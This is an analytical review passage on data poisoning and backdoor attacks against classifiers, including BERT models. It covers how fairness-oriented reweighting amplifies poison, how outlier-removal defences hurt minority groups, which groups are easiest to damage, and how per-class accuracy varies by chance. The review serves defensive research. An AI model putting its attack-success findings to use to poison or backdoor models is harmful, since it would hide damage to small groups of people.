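To isolate the effect of the extra weight, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared three versions of each method: one prevented from giving extra weight to any poison, one left unchanged, and one forced to give extra weight to all the poison. Each cell below lists the results in that order. For the subpopulation attack, ASR here means the relative fall in accuracy on the targeted group. For Gradient Matching, it means the share of chosen images that the model misclassified.

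| Method, data set, attack | ASR (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.5 / 20.4 / 20.9 | 81.4 / 78.0 / 76.9 | 91.0 / 86.7 / 86.4 |
| JTT, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 0.8 / 31.4 / 24.0 | 82.3 / 61.6 / 60.9 | 90.8 / 66.0 / 70.9 |
| JTT, Waterbirds, Gradient Matching | 13.3 / 20.0 / 20.0 | 75.9 / 76.1 / 76.1 | 91.3 / 89.9 / 89.9 |
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 0.3 / 97.7 / 97.7 | 79.2 / 79.3 / 79.7 | 83.6 / 82.6 / 82.9 |
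| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.4 / 15.8 / 16.5 | 79.3 / 77.3 / 74.1 | 93.1 / 79.4 / 76.4 |

The CelebA backdoor is the most alarming case because its success rate rose from almost zero to 97.7% while worst-group accuracy did not change and overall accuracy fell by only 1 percentage point. The subpopulation attack reduced overall accuracy by 25 points and would be obvious. The Gradient Matching result is very weak evidence because, with five chosen images and three runs, the difference between 13.3% and 20% is one image in one run. A repeat with 100 chosen images gave 5.6% and 8.6%.

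The near-zero starting points come from a version of JTT that still multiplies hundreds of clean images but not the poison, rather than from ordinary training. On Waterbirds, this dilutes the poison from 1% of the data to about 0.12%. Ordinary training would keep it at 1%, about eight times that share, so the figures don't measure how much easier the attack is under JTT than under ordinary training.

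One experiment compares JTT with ordinary training under the subpopulation attack on CelebA. With 1% poison, the attack cut the target group's accuracy by 14.1% under JTT and by 0.1% under ordinary training, though worst-group accuracy was still higher with JTT, at 77.9% against 45.0%. With 2% poison, the attack cut the target group's accuracy by 46.8% under JTT, and worst-group accuracy fell to 48.2%, against 45.6% for ordinary training. JTT therefore makes this attack more effective, and enough poison cancels nearly all of JTT's benefit to the smallest group.

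When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues gave the selected examples less weight on Waterbirds, lowering the factor from 100 to 20, the backdoor's success rate rose from 20.4% to 66.6%. They call this surprising and don't explain it.

The weakness also appears without deliberate poison. Some methods give more weight to high-loss examples instead of searching for groups. *Contextures* (2025) attributes these methods' unstable results on the COMPAS criminal records to outliers already in the data. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) gives the same vulnerability as the reason for developing a method that handles hidden groups and outliers together.

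### What removing outliers costs the smallest group

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIc, a sanitisation method from 2022. Each training example has a gradient, the direction in which it would push the model's parameters. During training, EPIc repeatedly drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest. Its designers reasoned that effective poison has to push the model in a direction that ordinary examples don't. Examples from a small minority group, such as a few dozen images of water-birds on land, also do this, so EPIc can drop them too.

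EPIc eventually removed nearly all the poison, but it removed images from the smallest group at a similar rate. It removed far fewer images from the large groups. Land-birds on water fell in between.

The next table again compares three versions of EPIc: one that could not remove any minority image, EPIc as designed, and one that removed minority images as early as possible. The CelebA experiment used a random tenth of the training data.

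| Data set, attack | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0 / 55.8 / 50.7 | 95.5 / 95.0 / 94.3 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1 / 55.3 / 48.1 | 94.6 / 94.2 / 93.9 | −0.3 / 0.2 / −0.1 |
| Waterbirds, Gradient Matching | 50.2 / 43.5 / 44.3 | 95.8 / 94.6 / 94.6 | 13.3 / 13.3 / 13.3 |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8 / 40.5 / 34.8 | 93.9 / 94.0 / 93.7 | 0.3 / 0.1 / 0.0 |

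On CelebA, accuracy for the worst group, blond men, fell from about 55% to 41%, while overall accuracy rose slightly. If blond men are as rare in the test set as in the training set, their loss of 14.3 percentage points lowers overall accuracy by only 0.13 points.

That 14.3 pp loss is the largest in the tests of EPIc on its own, and the loss shrinks as the data set grows. It was 9.2 pp with a fifth of CelebA, 3.9 pp with half, and 2.3 pp with all of it. The 2.3 pp loss is less than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, the loss was 0.3 pp with 2% poison instead of 1%. Perhaps a larger data set contains enough blond men that their gradients no longer look isolated, although their share of the data is the same.

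The comparison's baseline is also too favorable, because the minority's share of the data rises when EPIc has to spare every minority image but can still drop images from the large groups. An undefended model would be a fairer baseline, but the paper doesn't report one for these tests. In the subpopulation experiment on the full CelebA set, ordinary undefended models had a worst-group accuracy of 41% to 47%, and EPIc's 43.6% on the full set is within that range. The attacks and training settings differed, so this is only a rough check, but EPIc may have left accuracy on blond men about where ordinary training leaves it.

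There is better evidence that filters remove minority examples disproportionately than that this removal lowers performance on minority groups, and the disparity also appears in filters built for other purposes. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a filter meant to protect privacy by removing training examples that a model would memorise. On ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour plays the role that the background plays in Waterbirds, the filter removed minority examples more often and reduced the model's performance on those groups more. The paper describes this bias as nearly unavoidable, because models memorise unusual examples the most. A standard measure of memorisation was 1.145 for a test example planted in a minority group and 0.043 for one planted in a majority group.

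Large filtered data sets may hide the same problem. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), researchers removed the most outlying 10% of a poisoned set of captioned web images and retrained the model. Clean performance hardly changed, which they interpret as a sign that web data contain many noisy and anomalous examples. That may be right, but average performance would also hardly change if some of the discarded images showed rare but legitimate subjects. Removing 5% was enough to stop every kind of trigger they tried, so the 10% cut discarded twice as much data as necessary. *FIDA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in face recognition, leaves the question of how often defences wrongly flag each demographic group to future work.

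### Discounting unusual participants

In federated learning, the server never sees the training examples, so it can only sanitise the updates that participants send. One way to do this is to change each parameter by the median of the proposed changes instead of the average. Suppose four of ten participants have pictures of a small group and propose raising a parameter by 1, while the other six propose no change. The average is 0.4, but the median is zero, so the parameter stays the same and the model learns nothing about the group through it.

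Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared three such defences with plain averaging, with 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. Trimmed Mean drops the two highest and two lowest proposals for each parameter. SparseFed applies only the largest changes, which in this experiment affected fewer than 5% of the parameters. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

| Defence | Minority examples | Fall in worst-group accuracy | Fall in overall accuracy |
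|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Spread over all participants | 23.7 ± 7.3 pp | −0.2 ± 0.3 pp |
| Trimmed Mean | Spread over all participants | 45.7 ± 8.8 pp | 10.6 ± 3.5 pp |
| SparseFed, no momentum | Spread over all participants | 45.4 ± 27.7 pp | 11.0 ± 17.7 pp |
| SparseFed, with momentum | Spread over all participants | 42.7 ± 24.3 pp | 19.0 ± 14.6 pp |
| SparseFed, with momentum | Held by 10% of participants | 55.1 ± 21.6 pp | 12.3 ± 16.3 pp |

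The median row is the clearest evidence in the paper that a defence can harm a small group without lowering overall accuracy. Compared with an undefended model, the group lost nearly 24 points. The other defences did more damage, but they also hurt the model as a whole, and SparseFed's results varied greatly between runs.

Robust rules for combining updates can reduce the influence of large participants as well as small ones. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight ways of combining updates on real medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. When every participant was weighted equally, the robust rules discounted whichever one sent the most atypical updates. In the heart disease data, this was the smallest participant, a Swiss centre with 6% of the training records. In the breast cancer and skin lesion data, larger institutions tended to lose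 influence.

Malkani also trained matching models without the attacking hospital, to separate the harm of the attack from the harm of losing that hospital's honest data. When the largest skin centre turned malicious, the rules that ignore size lost 7.5 to 10.4 pp from the absence of its honest images and only 2.3 to 3.8 pp from the attack itself. Even a perfectly accurate filter would therefore not have prevented most of the loss.

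### What the impossibility result covers

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, loss alone can't keep poison out of the examples chosen for extra weight. Two classes and two values of the background attribute make four groups. Let p_g be the average probability that the model gives to the correct label on group g. If an attacker flips the labels of images from group g, the model gives the flipped label an average probability of 1 − p_g.

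Let m be the group that the model has learned best. Poison is scarce, so they assume that the model fits this group better than any poison:

p_m > 1 − p_g for every group g.

Rearranging gives 1 − p_m < p_g. The left side is the average probability the model assigns to the label on poison made from group m, so the model fits this poison worse than it fits any legitimate group, however small.

An experiment on CelebA supports this. The model had the lowest average loss on non-blond men, and a backdoor made from their photographs succeeded 97.7% of the time under JTT. A backdoor made from photographs of blond men, who had the highest loss, succeeded 0.1% of the time. The model tends to misclassify blond men as non-blond, so flipping their label creates easy examples that JTT is unlikely to pick out.

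To get from averages to single examples, the theorem assumes that the probabilities for the poison and the legitimate group are independent and have the same standard deviation σ. Let μ_c and μ_p be their averages. If

σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) × (μ_c − μ_p)/2,

then a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random legitimate one with probability above 1 − ε.

This condition is demanding. Suppose the model gives the right label an average probability of 0.95 on its best group, which implies 0.05 on the poison, and 0.40 on the minority. A 90% guarantee then requires σ to be at most about 0.04, so all minority images must be almost equally difficult. If the model were sometimes confidently right and sometimes confidently wrong on a group, σ would be nearly 0.5. The theorem also does not cover clean-label poison.

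The proof supports only half of the claimed conflict. If poison has the highest losses of all, a method that gives extra weight to every example above some loss threshold can't reach the minority without also including the poison. But a defence that removed only the examples with the very highest losses would remove the poison first and could stop before it reached the minority. The evidence that sanitisation can't do this in practice comes from the experiments.

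### Using both kinds of method together

One compromise is to use a defence to pick out the poison, then give extra weight to the remaining difficult examples. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds with the backdoor. They ran EPIc first, then JTT, and gave no extra weight to anything EPIc had flagged. EPIc flags more examples the later it stops.

| When EPIc stops | Worst-group accuracy | ASR | Overall accuracy |
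|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 78.0% | 20.4% | 86.7% |
| Epoch 3 | 76.5% | 14.8% | 91.9% |
| Epoch 5 | 73.4% | 6.7% | 82.8% |
| Epoch 7 | 42.3% | 0.9% | 93.4% |
| If it flagged only the poison | 81.4% | 0.5% | 91.0% |

Pushing the attack success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by over 35 points, because EPIc had by then flagged most water-birds on land and JTT could no longer help them. This setting also had the highest overall accuracy in the table, so a developer who chose a model by overall accuracy would pick the one that is worst for the smallest group.

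The paper counts the attempt as a failure, which seems a little harsh for the middle setting. That setting cut the attack's success by two thirds with a loss of 4.6 points, although its results varied by about 7 points between runs. Whether a 6.7% success rate is low enough depends on how much a single success is worth to the attacker.

Detecting triggers after training didn't work either. STRIP alters each input and flags it if the model's confidence stays unusually high. On a backdoored model trained with JTT, no threshold caught the triggered images without also flagging clean ones. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suspect that the heavy regularisation lowers the model's confidence on all inputs.

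### Defences that may avoid the conflict

Some defences assume the opposite, that a model learns a trigger faster than real objects. They look for the examples that are easiest to learn, so they should leave difficult minority images alone. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues accept this but doubt that it helps much, because a trigger that appears on only a few images is not easy to learn. They didn't test such a defence. If they are right, it would protect small groups only against attackers who can add a lot of poison.

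Other defences compare the training data with a small set of examples known to be clean, typically 10 to 1,000 of them. A random sample of 1,000 Waterbirds images would include about 12 water-birds on land, and a sample of 10 would probably include none. The defence might then treat the whole group as suspect. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that a trusted set with enough examples of every group could solve this, but they warn it may be hard to collect and keep free of poison.

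The most developed recent attempt, *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses a trusted set in federated learning. Some fair training rules multiply each participant's update by its loss, to give more weight to participants the model serves badly. Size alone then can't distinguish an honest participant with twice the loss from an attacker who doubles an ordinary update, so *FUSE* also checks the update's direction. The server uses 20 trusted examples per class to work out the direction in which each class pushes the model. An honest update should be a mixture of these directions with no negative amounts, and the server rejects updates that are far too large or that fit no such mixture.

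On CIFAR-10, FUSE's accuracy under the most damaging of seven attacks was 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for the best competing method, and its accuracy for the worst-served tenth of participants was 63.6% instead of 30.5%. Across four data sets, FUSE rejected at most 9.7% of the honest updates with high losses. When there was no attack, it reduced accuracy by up to 2.6 points.

This is progress for participants who are badly served because they hold an unusual mix of classes. But the theory assumes that each class looks the same for every participant, and a water-bird on land breaks that assumption. Twenty trusted water-birds drawn at random from Waterbirds would include about one on land on average, and none about a third of the time. *FedTilt* (2025) has a similar gap. It combines a setting that evens out accuracy between classes with one that suppresses outliers, and both work in a toy example.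 But the outliers in that example are stray points from a widely scattered class, not a small group that looks like stray points.

Knowing the groups makes the problem easier. Cao (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, proves that an algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best possible worst-group result even when an attacker corrupts labels arbitrarily. The proof covers a single artificial neuron and requires each example's group to be known. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, review how protections against different risks interfere with each other. One remedy they list is to train the outlier detector so that its scores don't correlate with sensitive attributes such as race or sex. This also requires someone to record those attributes. Developers often can't, which is why they turned to JTT and GEORGE.

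## What makes a class or group easy to damage

Developers who can't record who belongs to every group could still protect the most vulnerable groups if they knew which those were. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the same relative amount of poison did far more damage to some groups than to others. They suggested that groups close to the decision boundary, where the model has low confidence, might be easier to attack, but they didn't report testing this. A group may also be easier to damage if it is small or separable, meaning that the model can change its answers for the group without changing them for anyone else. The model's capacity may matter too, because a more flexible model can separate more groups.

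### Measuring difficulty by the poison required

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, tested several of these properties on thousands of groups. Their model was a linear support vector machine, which divides two classes with a straight border. They attacked only examples with the negative label and scored each group by

difficulty = (fewest poisoned examples that make the model misclassify half the group) / (number of clean training examples).

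They set the goal at misclassifying half of a group's members because, in earlier tests that required misclassifying every member, a few outliers often determined the score. They left out groups in which the clean model already misclassified at least half the members, since those groups met the goal without any poisoning.

Nobody knows the true minimum number of poisoned examples, so Rose and colleagues ran several attacks on each group and kept the smallest successful one. Each attack starts from a target model, which misclassifies the group but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible, and then adds examples that pull training towards it. The choice of target model greatly affects the size of the attack. For one group, a good target needed 87 poisoned examples and a poor one 647. Their main method, model-targeted poisoning, produced the smallest attack for every group, always beating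 the rival KKT attack. A better attack could still lower some of the scores.

### Overlapping and well-separated classes

Rose and colleagues generated 1,430 two-dimensional data sets, varying the distance between the two classes and the share of labels assigned at random. They split each data set into 16 clusters and treated the negative examples in each cluster as a group. This gave 12,317 groups that needed at least one poisoned example.

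When the classes overlapped, almost every group was easy to attack, because many points lay close to the border and a small shift in it misclassified them. In one such data set of 2,000 points, the hardest group illustrated required 70 poisoned examples, or 3.5% of the data. In a data set with well-separated classes, the illustrated groups required poisoned examples equal to between 5% and 36% of the data. An average cluster there held about 6% of the data, so attacking the hardest group required several times as many poisoned examples as there were points in an average cluster.

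Attack difficulty also varied widely in the UCI Adult income data. Rose and colleagues used a version with 15,682 training records and formed 4,338 groups from up to three attributes, such as occupation and sex. Attacks on 2,736 of these groups needed poison.

### Why closeness to the border is not enough

In both kinds of data, Rose and colleagues compared difficulty with four properties of each group: its size, the clean model's accuracy on it, the clean model's loss on it, and a quantity they call the model loss difference. Only the loss difference had a strong correlation with difficulty. It is

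min over h of [L(h) − L(f)],

where f is the clean model, L is the loss on the clean training data, and h ranges over the target models that misclassify at least half the group. A small value means that a model can get this group wrong and still fit everything else almost as well.

Two groups can be equally close to a model's decision border, and classified with equal confidence, yet differ in how easily poison damages them. This happens when clean data constrain the border much more around one group than the other. If the examples of a class lie in a row parallel to a straight border, a model can misclassify the group at the end by tilting the border slightly. To misclassify the group in the middle, it has to move the border across many of the other examples too. Rose and colleagues show a real pair of groups like this. The clean model classified both perfectly, and they were similar in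 size and distance from the border, but one took half as much poison to damage as the other.

The correlation arises partly because the loss difference comes from the same target models that guide the attacks. It also doesn't explain what makes a group easy to misclassify on its own. To calculate the loss difference, a developer would have to train target models for every group.

Rose and colleagues therefore looked for a more meaningful predictor in the income data. For each group of low earners, they calculated the share of high earners among everyone with the same attributes. Among groups that each made up 1% to 2% of the training data and that the clean model classified perfectly, the attack needed less poison when this share was higher, presumably because the high earners' records already make the model more likely to give the answer the attacker wants.

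This predictor failed because difficulty still varied widely among groups where the share was between 20% and 30%. Two similarly sized groups consisted of low-income women in clerical jobs, and the clean model classified both perfectly. The group whose relationship status was "not in family" had a difficulty of 0.07, or about 1,100 poisoned records, while the "unmarried" group had a difficulty of 0.02, or about 310.

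### Low confidence and unstable predictions

Confidence in the finished model may also be the wrong thing to measure. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, studied attacks on single images, each meant to make the model assign one image to a chosen class. They measured how consistently models classify an image during training on clean data:

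EPA = (1/MN) Σ Σ 1[fₘₙ(x) = y].

Here fₘₙ is the model after pass n through the data in training run m, and y is the correct label. EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy. For CIFAR-10, each image's score averages 4,000 predictions, from 100 runs of 40 passes each.

Attacks on aeroplane images succeeded 47.3% of the time for the 50 images with the highest EPA and 93.8% for the 50 with the lowest. The model's confidence at the end of training didn't predict whether an attack would succeed. In one test, the average confidence in the correct label was above 99.8% for two sets of aeroplanes, but the attack succeeded on 46.8% of the set with the higher EPA and 90.5% of the set with the lower EPA. An image that the finished model classifies correctly with high confidence can therefore still be easy to attack if earlier versions of the model often misclassified it.

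The clean model already misclassifies some low-EPA images, so those images are poor evidence that low-EPA images are easier to attack. But the difference remained when Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained only the last layer of a network and used only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. One attack then succeeded on 94.7% of low-EPA images and 49.8% of high-EPA images. A weaker attack succeeded on 28.4% and 1.2%, respectively.

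Cats and dogs, on which the clean model was relatively inaccurate, were also generally easier to attack than other classes. Even with the least effective target class, attacks on cats succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 57% for aeroplanes. This fits Rose and colleagues' finding that groups are easier to attack where classes overlap.

EPA is much less useful outside these extremes. Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with success was −0.14 for one attack and −0.51 for another. It failed altogether on Tiny ImageNet, where in one test the attack succeeded on 65.6% of the most consistently classified images and only 25.0% of the least consistent. Xu, Zhang and colleagues suspect that 500 images per class were too few for the model to learn the classes well, so its training history wasn't informative.

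### Small groups and the amount of poison

Whether small groups are easier to damage depends on how much poison the attacker can add. An attacker with a fixed amount of poison can more easily outnumber the clean examples of a small group, which is why Chang and colleagues' strongest attack put most of its poison in the smallest subgroup. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) raises the same concern about languages with little text online, where poison could make up a larger share of the text, but it does not measure this.

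In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) scaled the amount of poison to the size of the group. They flipped labels on existing training examples until the group had α wrong labels for every right one. At α = 2, two thirds of the group's labels were wrong, whether it had 30 members or 30,000.

Poisoning did little damage to the smallest groups. Average target damage was 4 percentage points for the smallest groups in CivilComments, a set of internet comments that the model had to classify as toxic or not, and 9 points for those in CelebA. It damaged larger groups much more. At α = 2, the average target damage over four models was 48 points for a group of 314 comments and 79 points for a group of 5,541.

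Rose and colleagues found no strong correlation between size and difficulty, but the two results may be compatible. If damaging a group took 200 poisoned examples whatever its size, Rose's difficulty score would be the same for every group. But an attacker who flipped two thirds of the labels would poison only 20 examples in a group of 30, which is too few to damage it, and 2,000 in a group of 3,000, which is more than enough. This can't be the whole explanation, since the two experiments used very different models.

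Gupta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, particularly where groups are underrepresented. That is misleading for groups with only a few dozen examples, but it makes more sense for a group like the 314 comments, which were about 0.1% of the training data but numerous enough for the attack to work.

### Whether larger models suffer more

Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments to measure how model size affects the damage. They formed groups from ethnicity, gender and education in the income data, from topic and toxicity in the comments, and from features such as age, hair colour and skin tone in the photographs. The groups ranged from 29 to 31,282 comments and from 226 to 60,026 photographs. The last two columns show the relative increase in average target damage from the smallest model to the largest.

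| Data set and task | Training examples | Groups | Models | Extra damage, α = 1 | Extra damage, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, income | 32,561 | 63 | Logistic regression and small neural networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments, toxicity | 269,037 | 32 | Four versions of BERT | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA, gender | 162,770 | 9 | ResNets with 11 to 45 million parameters | 0% | 22% |

A more accurate model has more accuracy to lose, which could explain part of this. It doesn't explain all of it, because some larger models ended up less accurate than smaller ones. At α = 2, the largest language model, DistilBERT, was less accurate than the smallest, BERT Tiny, on 21 of the 32 groups of comments.

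Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. The group of 314 non-toxic comments on Buddhist topics lost 2 points of accuracy with BERT Tiny and 82 points with BERT Medium. For the largest groups, the models differed by only 1 or 2 points at α = 2, probably because so much poison can shift even a rigid model's decision boundary. Group size alone doesn't determine how much the choice of model matters, though. For the group of 3,111 toxic comments about Black people, damage differed by at most 22 points between models.

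Jagielski and colleagues found a similar pattern at α = 1. Mean damage to the five worst clusters rose from 32.7 to 61.6 points on CIFAR-10 when they replaced a small network with a fully fine-tuned VGG-16. It rose from 13.2 to 38.5 points on the face photographs and from 2.9 to 12.9 on the film reviews. But for the faces and reviews, the "small" and "large" models were the same network with different numbers of parameters trained (8,000 or 134 million for the faces). These two comparisons therefore show the effect of training more of a network, not the effect of using a larger one. The worst face cluster at α = 2 was an exception to the pattern, losing 55.6 points in the small model and 45.5 in the large one.

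A toy experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests why model capacity matters. They poisoned one of 25 clusters in a two-dimensional data set. Logistic regression draws a straight border, which hardly moved because correctly labelled neighbours held it in place. A two-layer network with 300 nodes bent its border around the poisoned cluster. The group in the middle of the row would be hard to damage in Rose's linear model for the same reason, but a flexible model could misclassify it while still classifying its neighbours correctly. A group's separability therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

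### Local rules and the long tail

Jagielski and colleagues propose that large models learn local rules, meaning that they classify each subpopulation mostly from its own examples. They prove that a model relying only on those examples can't resist an attack that gives a group more false labels than it has correct ones, because the model can't distinguish the false labels from the correct ones. If a training set has 1,000 examples and the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 poisoned examples are enough with a probability above 99.3%, because the training set will rarely contain more than 20 members of that group.

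Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) shows theoretically that close to optimal accuracy on long-tailed data can require memorising some training labels. Many data sets are long-tailed, meaning they contain a large number of rare kinds of example with very few instances each. A model memorises an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably wouldn't have done so without it. When a rare kind appears only once in the training data, the other examples give little information about its label, so the model has to memorise that one example to get similar cases right later.

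The ability to learn a rare case from a single correct label also leaves a model open to poisoning, because the model can learn the case from a single wrong label too. According to *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023), a review, a mislabelled example and a useful example of a rare group are statistically indistinguishable during training.

Experiments give the theory some support. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang found that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled examples, but also examples that significantly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, suppressing memorisation to resist poison would reduce accuracy even further. A survey, *Trustworthy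 Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites supporting results for images and text but says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical data sets.

The smallest groups in *Fragile Giants* don't fit the simplest version of this account. If the model had treated each group as a unit, flipping two thirds of its labels should have been enough to damage it. Perhaps the rare kinds in Feldman's theory are sets of near look-alikes, while 226 older blond people with pale skin may look different from each other. The model could memorise each wrong label and apply it only to photographs that closely resemble the mislabelled one. Gupta and colleagues likewise suggest that the model doesn't generalise the flipped labels across a small group.

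### When a demographic group is also a group to the model

The clustering experiments support the idea that an attack works best on groups whose members the model represents similarly. Jagielski and colleagues clustered CIFAR-10 images by raw pixels and by features from four successive layers of the small network, then attacked the clusters at α = 1.

| Clusters formed from | Mean damage, five worst clusters | Mean damage, ten worst clusters |
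|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 18.7 pp | 15.7 pp |
| Layer 1 | 29.0 pp | 25.7 pp |
| Layer 2 | 31.3 pp | 27.0 pp |
| Layer 3 | 30.5 pp | 28.3 pp |
| Layer 4 | 32.7 pp | 29.7 pp |

The paper describes the rise as monotonic, which is true for the ten worst clusters but not quite for the five worst. Most of the increase came with the first layer. Clusters based on a different network's features were much less effective, as the earlier test with ResNet-50 showed.

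Attacks on fixed lists of images also work better when the images are clustered. In the earlier Witches' Brew test, clustering made the attack 86% more successful on average. Jagielski and colleagues found a similar effect with an older attack that alters a single training image to make a model misclassify 30 photographs of dogs. They tried ten clustered sets of photographs and ten random ones. Among the five most vulnerable sets of each kind, the average success rate was 60% for clustered sets and 24% for random ones. This evidence is weak, because the attack failed completely on several sets and the most vulnerable set of each kind was entirely misclassified.

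If separability drives vulnerability, a demographic minority is an easy target only if the model also represents its members separately. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest this. For groups that made up about 3% of the training data, the largest model lost up to 80 points in the income data, but only about 35 in the comments and 25 in the photographs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because the income records list the attributes that define each group, while the comments contain a few words that reveal the group and the photographs require the model to infer age or skin tone. However, the data sets also differ in their tasks and models, and Jagielski and colleagues did damage some groups defined by race and age in a model given only pixels. A better test would compare groups of equal size within one model and check whether those with more distinct features are damaged more.

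An attacker can still damage a group that the model doesn't separate from others, but the attack will harm outsiders too. *Spattack* (2025) describes this in recommender systems, where attacks designed to influence all users can't easily affect a chosen subgroup without affecting everyone else. This makes an attack easier to notice but increases the number of people it harms.

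## Whether hidden damage can be told from chance and detected

Many of the losses described above affected classes with 100 test images or groups with a few dozen. Accuracy on samples that small can vary noticeably between models that differ only in their random starting point. Researchers need to know how much accuracy would fall by chance alone before they attribute a loss to an attack or a repair.

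### Sampling error in a single class

Accuracy on a class is an estimate from a limited number of images. If the true accuracy is p and the test set has n images of the class, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a class's measured accuracy is 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 test images and 90% accuracy, as for a typical class in CIFAR-10. It is 4.7 percentage points with 100 test images and 66% accuracy, as in CIFAR-100.

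Comparing two models on the same images needs a different formula, because the models agree on most images and only the disagreements affect the result. Suppose a repair switches predictions between right and wrong on a share f of a class's n images, and each switch is equally likely to go in either direction. The model's true accuracy on the class is unchanged, but its measured accuracy still changes, with a standard error of √(f/n). For a class of 100 images in which a fifth of the predictions switch, the standard error is 4.5 pp.

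Looking for the worst class makes chance losses look larger. Among 100 independent classes, the largest chance loss averages about 2.5 standard errors, and the 20 largest average about 1.4. The table applies these figures to 100 classes of 100 images each, where no class's true accuracy has changed.

| Predictions that change between right and wrong | Standard error for one class | Expected tail loss | Expected worst-class loss |
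|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 pp | 3.1 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 12.5% | 3.5 pp | 4.9 pp | 8.9 pp |
| 20% | 4.5 pp | 6.2 pp | 11.2 pp |
| 30% | 5.5 pp | 7.6 pp | 13.7 pp |

These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment. The calculation assumes that every class has the same share of changed predictions, but difficult classes probably have a larger share.

### Repair losses compared with the chance baseline

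Song and colleagues don't provide such a baseline. Their appendices list seeds and training settings, but not standard errors, significance tests or results for a repaired clean model. They also don't report how many predictions each repair changed.

The next table compares some of their CIFAR-100 results with the baseline for 20% changed predictions. The chance figures allow for the change in overall accuracy, so if a repair raised accuracy by 2 pp, the expected losses are 2 pp smaller.

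| Repair and attack | Tail loss: measured | Tail loss: by chance | Worst-class loss: measured | Worst-class loss: by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, WaNet | 3.3 pp | 4.2 pp | 9.0 pp | 9.2 pp |
| ANP, Input-Aware | 6.4 pp | 6.0 pp | 11.3 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Fine-tuning, BadNets | 7.1 pp | 6.8 pp | 13.7 pp | 11.8 pp |
| ANP, WaNet | 4.3 pp | 4.0 pp | 16.7 pp | 9.0 pp |
| D3, Input-Aware | 11.1 pp | 5.5 pp | 25.0 pp | 10.5 pp |
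| ANP, BadNets | 12.4 pp | 8.1 pp | 52.0 pp | 13.1 pp |

Chance could explain all of the first two rows and most of the third. Repeating each repair three times doesn't rule this out, because Song and colleagues took the largest loss in each repetition and then averaged the three.

Chance can't explain the last two rows. Even if every prediction had changed between right and wrong, the expected worst-class loss for D3 would be only about 24 pp. ANP's 52 pp loss is more than 11 standard errors, and it fell on the target class in all three repetitions.

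The 52 pp loss must come from ANP, because the five other methods repaired the same backdoored model and lowered the target class's accuracy by only 2 to 8 pp. Repetition across the three ANP repairs would be weaker evidence on its own than it seems, since all three started from that model. If the model happened to do unusually well on one class's test images, any repair would tend to lower that class's accuracy each time.

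Some of the losses on German traffic signs are measured on very few images. The target-class losses there are all multiples of 0.56 pp, which is consistent with a class of 60 test images and results averaged over three repetitions. In a class that size, a loss of 5 pp is three images.

### How much identical training runs differ

Training involves several random steps even without poison. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) lists the split of the data, the initial weights, the order of the examples, random changes to the images and neurons switched off at random. These steps affect overall accuracy slightly. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a CIFAR-10 network trained with 500 random seeds reached an accuracy around 90.5% about as often as one around 91.0%.

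Accuracy varies much more between runs for single classes than it does overall. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained identical networks ten times on clean data. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation of overall accuracy was 0.25 pp, but for single classes it was up to 23 times as large, or nearly 6 pp. For a class with a standard deviation that large, two clean runs would typically differ by about 8 pp. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation for a class was at most four times that of overall accuracy.

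Fixing the random seed does not remove this variation. Graphics processors add numbers in an unpredictable order, which changes the rounding, and training amplifies these tiny differences. When Zhuang and colleagues fixed every seed and used the same hardware, the standard deviation of overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 was still 0.28 percentage points.

In the CelebA photographs, their results varied most for men and older people, few of whom had the attribute the model was predicting. Only 1,387 men had it, or 0.8% of the data. A researcher comparing one clean model with one poisoned model could easily mistake this variation for an attack on a minority.

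### Real changes and small test sets

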